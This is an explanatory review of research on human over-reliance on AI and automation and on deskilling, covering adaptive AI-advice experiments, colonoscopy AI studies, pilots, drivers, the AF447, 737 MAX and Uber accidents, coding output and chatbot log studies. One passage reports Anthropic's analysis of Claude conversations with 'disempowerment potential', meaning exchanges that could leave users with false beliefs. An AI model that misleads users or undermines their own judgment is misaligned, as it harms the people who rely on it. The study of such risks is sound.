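In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues let a program choose the kind of help for each question. Participants picked the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. The program could show a recommendation with an explanation, the explanation alone, a button for requesting both, or nothing.

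The program learned from 142 people who had received these kinds of help more or less at random. It sorted their decisions into 64 situations, defined by the topic of the question, whether the AI was right, the person's need for cognition and two measures of their knowledge. In each situation, it chose the help that had produced the most correct answers if the gowas accuracy, or the best answers on later questions without AI if the goal was learning. The data were thin for this purpose, because 24 assisted questions per person gave only about 13 decisions for each combination of situation and help.

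Two experiments with new participants, 316 in the first and 964 in the second, compared these policies with fixed kinds of help. In both experiments, the policy for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than always showing a recommendation, for people with high and low need for cognition. In some groups, people and the AI together also outperformed the AI alone. People with high need for cognition scored 75 percent in the first experiment, compared with 71.4 percent for the AI, and those with low need for cognition scored 77 percent in the second, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI.

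But the program was given information about whether the AI was right, and it mostly showed correct recommendations and often withheld incorrect ones. Harvard's engineering school describes the program as taking the AI's confidence into account, but in these experiments that "confidence" was whether the AI was actually right. A real system would have to rely on its own estimate, and the language model that Xu and colleagues tested was about as confident when wrong as when right.

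A system that could identify all its own errors could answer the 71.4 percent of questions it gets right and leave the rest to the person. If the person got 59 percent of the remaining questions right, which was the unaided score in the group that reached 75 percent, the total would be about 88 percent instead of 75. The experiments show that withholding bad advice helps, but they don't show that a program can identify bad advice.

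The results for learning are weaker. In the first experiment, people with low need for cognition did better on the final questions without AI after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy. This did not happen for people with high need for cognition, or for either group in the larger second experiment. The learning policy did not beat always showing a recommendation in either experiment. Neither experiment had a group that practised without AI, so they can't show whether any of these kinds of help reduced people's skill.

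One finding suggests that people can learn more from an AI's help while also over-relying on it more. In the second experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also followed the AI's errors more often. An explanation can be factually correct and still support the wrong choice. For example, someone who wants to become flexible might read that running is intense exercise, think about it, and learn something about running but choose the wrong exercises. The two differences were only just statistically significant, and the overall comparison of learning across the six kinds of help was not significant.

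Participants did not seem to dislike adaptive help. In the first experiment, each group trusted one of the adaptive policies more than constant recommendations, but the second experiment found no significant differences in trust or enjoyment. When help was optional, many people with low need for cognition received almost none. In the data used to train the program, this group clicked the button for advice only 21 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others.

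### Comparing the designs

Each design does well on some outcomes, but none of the experiments measured everything a buyer would want to know.

| Design | Result with assistance | Later result without it | Willingness to use it | Length of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot help that fades to zero | Smaller initial errors than without help | No detectable difference from unaided practice | Not reported | 200 assisted steps |
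| Proximal State Nudging | Fewer collisions than practicing alone | Better than blended control, mixed against practicing alone | Not reported | About an hour |
| Cognitive forcing | Same average accuracy as immediate advice, better when the AI is wrong | Not tested | Slightly lower, could be chance | About 15 minutes |
| Adaptive policy for accuracy | Better than constant recommendations | No clear difference from constant recommendations | Trust and enjoyment only | About 14 minutes in the larger experiment |
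| Adaptive policy for learning | Usually worse than the policy for accuracy | No better than constant recommendations | Trust and enjoyment only | About 14 minutes in the larger experiment |

The case for using these designs in long-term work therefore rests mostly on prediction. The clearest evidence that people learn as much with help as they would alone comes from robots that gradually reduce their help, but the task was simple and the robot could measure the error at every step. A writing assistant has no such measurement for deciding when to reduce its help. Bastani and colleagues' tutor, which withheld direct answers, is the closest equivalent for schoolwork, and it produced no detectable gain on the exam. According to the models of skill, a little unaided practice may also not be enough.

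Outside the laboratory, people's willingness to use the design may matter most. A patient goes to rehabilitation to practise, but an employee usually wants to finish the task and can often switch to a tool that gives the answer. Suppose ordinary assistance leaves people 8 points below the level they would have reached by practising alone, and a better design reduces this shortfall to 2 points. If half of them switch back to the ordinary tool, the average shortfall is 5 points. Switching back is a realistic worry because many developers in METR's second experiment held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

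A useful trial would randomly assign workers to ordinary assistance or to assistance that keeps them practising. Over several months, it would let them switch and record how often they do. It would test everyone without assistance at intervals and include a group that works without AI, if enough people would agree to join that group. The main analysis would have to keep people who switched in their original groups. Otherwise, the results for the assistance that preserves practice would come mainly from people who like to practise.

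## Observations of systems in use

Field data cover things that short experiments leave out, such as years of use, real consequences and rare failures. But in the field, people and employers usually decide who uses AI and when. Nobody can observe how the same people would have performed without it, so researchers have to compare users with their own past or with other people, and either comparison can mislead.

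### Colonoscopies without AI at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the system was switched on or off according to the date of the examination. The main comparison is between colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and those performed without AI in the three months after it. The same 19 endoscopists worked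 in both periods. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The clinicians' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the first period to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the second, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower in the second period.

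| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI, after its introduction | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4 percent | 21.0 percent | 8 |
| 2 | 21.7 percent | 20.9 percent | 1 |
| 3 | 39.7 percent | 27.6 percent | 12 |
| 4 | 22.9 percent | 19.0 percent | 4 |

The rate fell at every centre, but mostly at the two where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without Centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, and the interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.6. Excluding the centre with the largest fall after seeing the results biases the estimate towards a smaller fall, but it shows how much the finding depends on one centre. The five women among the endoscopists also account for about two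 thirds of the fall. Their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

### Patients, workload and attention

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The analysis adjusts for both differences, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

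Workload may matter more. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. People who had been waiting may have had less urgent symptoms, and busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether the endoscopists were less careful, because they had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter.

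The colonoscopies with AI had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, lower than the 28.4 percent that the endoscopists had achieved without AI a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but a randomized trial of the same system had found that it raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms, which would have taken the rate from 28.4 to about 34 percent. If the endoscopists had only become less watchful without AI, the system should have made up for it on the days when it was on. A change that affected both kinds of day, such as different patients or a heavier workload, fits these figures at least as well as deskilling does.

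Budzyń and colleagues also use the same figures to suggest that randomized trials have overstated the benefit of AI because the endoscopists in the control groups were using AI on other days and had become worse at working without it.

Endoscopists showed no sign of missing more of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 after, and the number of cancers they found went from six to eight. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in detection.

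If AI did cause the fall, a change in attention is a more plausible explanation than lost skill, because three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and the doctors may have kept this habit when it was off. Similarly, in the steering model, a person who is used to a helper corrects too gently after the helper is gone.

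The journal published several letters about the study. In one that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "skill reallocation". They argue that once a tool does a task reliably, clinicians practise it less and direct their attention elsewhere, which becomes unsafe only if the institution doesn't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is genuine.

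### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

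| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

AI helped the inexperienced group while it was in use. Neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced group, the interval extends to a loss of about 5 points, so the study doesn't exclude an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two studies' estimates for experienced endoscopists could be due to chance.

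The inexperienced endoscopists were still learning during the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, so their improvement could have hidden some deskilling. The outcome also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, where a loss of attention might mainly show up.

Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. AI might therefore affect attention, but only until people have worked without it for a while. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) by Okumura and colleagues, is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It reports on a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Procedures with and without AI took place side by side, as in Poland, but detection without AI did not decline. However,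 learning could have offset a loss over three years, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

None of these studies randomly assigned a group of endoscopists to keep working without AI. A study of US veterans' hospitals shows why a separate comparison group is useful. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 facilities that did not. Accounting for the decline at the facilities without AI raises the estimated benefit from 4.2 to about 4.9 percentage points. The study measured performance with AI available, so it can't show whether endoscopists who used AI became worse at working without it. Applying the same design to examinations without AI would do much to resolve the questions raised by the Polish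 result.

### Pilots and drivers

Pilots have used automation for much longer than endoscopists have used AI. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They varied how much automation the pilots could use and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, counted the tasks in which pilots made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

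The pilots had retained their hand-eye skills fairly well, even those who rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Pilots who did worse on these tasks tended to report more thoughts unrelated to flying while the automation was on.

This pattern suggests that pilots can still control an aircraft by hand after losing some of their ability to work out where it should go. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without automation, and keeping track of position in one's head may always have been the harder task. A third factor, such as fatigue or interest in the job, could also explain the link with wandering thoughts.

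Manual flying skill may be less durable than Casner and colleagues found. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite a simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, generally flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. But the two groups differed in more than practice, since pilots aren't assigned to long-haul routes at random.

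Regulators have acted before better evidence is available. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines to make sure their pilots keep practising manual flying and checking what the automation does.

Attention can change much faster than skill. In a US field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 20 volunteers drove cars with different driver-assistance systems for about a month while cameras recorded them (Reagan et al., 2021). Some of the cars could both stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver still had to supervise. By the end of the month, drivers using this combination were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

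Comparing the same drivers over time rules out the possibility that inattentive people chose the more automated car, but drivers may have learned to use the system on easier roads, where looking away is less dangerous. The trial measured behavior rather than crashes, which would be too rare to study among 20 people in a month.

A later study by the same institute found that drivers also adapt to monitoring. Fourteen people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. After the first week, they responded to inattention warnings sooner, so the warnings escalated much less often. But around the warnings, they looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how to keep warnings from escalating, so the drop in escalated warnings did not mean that they were paying more attention.

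### Three accidents

Accident investigators can reconstruct second by second how the coupling between a person and a machine failed. Their reports can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody writes reports on uneventful flights and drives. The first two cases below involve conventional automation rather than AI, but the feedback loops have the same structure.

In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the French investigators,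 who listed among the causes "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling".

The stall warning made the crew's task harder. Its computer rejected airspeed readings below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. For part of the descent, the warning's feedback to the crew therefore had the wrong sign. Investigators also found more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings and the crew had kept control, so the accident can't be used to estimate how often pilots fail after a sudden handover.

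Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down whenever a single airflow-angle sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In the first crash, Lion Air 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS then moved the stabilizer to lower the nose while the pilots moved it to raise the nose.

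The captain could interrupt MCAS with a switch on his control wheel, but it started again five seconds after he released the switch. He interrupted it more than 20 times. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot reverses only 1.5 of those degrees each time, the stabilizer is 4 degrees further out after four cycles, even though he has responded to every activation. The aircraft dived into the sea shortly after the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The crew's manual had not described MCAS, so they had to work out what was moving the stabilizer while they were correcting it. This loop can be explained without assuming that the crew relied too much on automation or failed to pay attention.

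In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety operator, whose job was to take over in such cases, had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

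The crash of Uber's test car is an example of the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described. The Board blamed the operator's distraction but also criticized Uber for failing to address complacency. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars some months before the crash. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings, so no feedback loop used the information needed to detect the over-reliance before the crash.

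### Coding activity and released software

In ordinary office work, failures are less visible, and organizations often judge AI by how much people produce with it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how far coding activity leads to finished products. Their data covered more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

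The table shows the estimated increase for developers who had adopted all the tools.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,630 percent |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180 percent |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 150 percent |
| Projects worked on | 50 percent |
| Releases | 30 percent |

The gap between the second and last rows is slightly exaggerated. As Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140 percent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 percent for releases. Most of the gain in commits still doesn't carry through to releases.

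Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review, test and release the code. They estimate that AI output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

with both inputs starting at 1. If code rises to 2.4 and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 23 percent. If code rises without limit, output rises by only 26 percent. Faster code generation then achieves almost nothing until review becomes faster too.

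In the study's data from four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

These results are observational, so something other than the tool may explain them. For example, a developer may adopt an AI tool just as she starts an ambitious project, which would raise her activity anyway. Demirer and colleagues address this by comparing each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI. Activity in the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. They also compare their estimate that autocomplete increases commits by about 40 percent with the results of three company experiments that gave randomly chosen developers access to an assistant. *The Effects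 of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports that those developers completed 26 percent more tasks, with an interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent. The two results are compatible, although commits and completed tasks are different measures.

Quartz (2026) points out that the study also leaves out companies' internal software and that code written now may be released months later. Nor can the study measure code quality directly. Still, an organization that counted commits would have concluded that AI had nearly tripled its output, and might have given AI more work as a result.

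The adenoma detection rate is an intermediate measure too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and that no randomized trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cancer or deaths from it.

### Chatbot logs and month-long trials

Companies that run chatbots can study how people delegate by analyzing logs of millions of conversations. Anthropic calls a conversation "directive" if the user hands over a whole task with little further interaction. In its Economic Index, which uses a language model to classify conversations, the directive share rose from 27 percent around the start of 2025 to 39 percent in August. Individual users may have delegated more, but the share is measured across conversations, so it would also rise if new users arrived with simpler tasks, even if no individual delegated more. The logs also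 don't record what happens after the user copies the answer, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a user who checks every line in another window from one who checks nothing.

Definitions matter even more for emotional dependence. Researchers who study companionship usually use "dependence" to mean a feeling, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot or a sense of needing it, rather than a fall in performance. Someone can have either kind without the other. For example, a programmer may be unable to work without her assistant but feel no attachment to it.

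*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses "over-reliance" for excessive dependence and "addiction" for a risk that comes from attachment to AI systems. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI safety research neglects addiction and deskilling. They searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 by keyword and found ten on cognitive and mental health risks and none on deskilling. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that studied deskilling under another name.

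In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT use through conversation logs and a randomized trial. An automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations found that emotional use was rare overall and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, each randomly assigned to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

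People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers did not assign the amount of time, however, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The trial also had no group that avoided chatbots for the same four weeks, so it can compare versions of the chatbot but can't show whether using it made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

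In a 2026 study, researchers at Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others. The researchers assessed risk from the text alone and couldn't follow users afterward to confirm whether harm occurred.

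### What self-reports can establish

Questionnaires are a good way to find out whether people feel attached to a chatbot, trust a detection system or find its alarms annoying. They can also reveal reasons that logs don't record, such as why someone switched the system off. In the veterans' study, half of the endoscopists who answered the survey said that the system produced too many false alarms. Their complaint matters even if the true number is modest, because people who are tired of alarms may start to ignore them.

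People are much less reliable about effects. To judge whether AI helps her, a person has to compare her results with what they would have been without it, which she never sees. In the same survey, 40 percent of endoscopists perceived no effect on their detection rate, although the average rate at their facilities had risen. Some of them may have been right about their own rates. An endoscopist would need hundreds of examinations to distinguish a gain of 5 percentage points from luck. The developers in METR's study did every task themselves and still misjudged whether AI made them faster.

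Self-reports are also limited as evidence about skill. An employee who says she could still do the job without AI is predicting, and one who fears that her skills are fading may only have noticed how pleasant the tool is to use. On some questions, self-reports can be improved by asking at a better time. Casner and colleagues asked pilots during the flight what they were thinking about, which relies much less on memory than asking about a typical month.

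### What an organization could log

An organization might notice that its staff accept more and more of an AI system's output. This could be over-reliance or a sensible response to a better system. In the invented example below, the acceptance rate rises from 90 to 96 percent in both cases.

| Per 100 outputs | First month | A year later, justified reliance | A year later, over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
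| Accepted | 90 | 96 | 96 |
| Right | 90 | 97 | 90 |
| Wrong and accepted | 4 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 10 |

To tell the cases apart, the organization needs to know which outputs were wrong. It can have an expert review a random sample without seeing what the employee decided. The sample must include accepted outputs, because that is where the unnoticed errors are, and it must be large. If 3 percent of outputs are wrong, a review of 1,000 outputs finds about 30 errors, and the estimated share of errors that employees accept would have a margin of about 17 percentage points either way. Planting known errors provides more cases. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and recording whether the screener reacts. The organization must remove any planted errors that employees accept before they do harm.

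Because skipping a check can be reasonable, the log should include how long checks take and the consequences of uncorrected errors. It should also record the checks themselves, such as whether the employee opened the source document. But people can learn to produce whatever behavior is being logged, as the Tesla drivers show. If staff opened more documents but caught no more errors, that would suggest they were opening documents without reading them.

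Performance without AI should be recorded separately. Van de Sande and colleagues propose auditing performance with and without AI as two indicators and scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. The cases people do without AI should be chosen at random, as with Huang and Vishnoi's probe tasks. Where switching the AI off could harm someone, employees can record their own answers on a random few percent of cases before they see the AI's advice. They can still use the advice in their final decision, and their first answer shows what they would have done without it, apart from any extra care they take because they know it is being recorded.

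Such a record is an imprecise measure of one person's performance when it covers few cases. In the Polish study, endoscopists performed an average of 42 colonoscopies each in the first period. With a true detection rate of 28 percent, chance would typically move one endoscopist's result by about 7 percentage points. An organization that ranked its staff on changes of that size would mostly be ranking them by luck. It can still detect a change of 6 points across a department if it collects about 800 cases in each period.

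The organization also needs a comparison group affected by the same changes in season and workload. This is easiest to arrange when the system is first introduced. The organization can introduce it in a few departments at a time, in random order, and measure unaided performance in all of them from the start. The departments still waiting then show what would have happened without AI. If unaided performance falls everywhere, the cause is probably something other than the system, such as different patients or more work. If it falls only where the system is in use, the organization has found deskilling, or at least a loss of attention. It can tell which by having some of those people work without the system for a few weeks and then testing them again.
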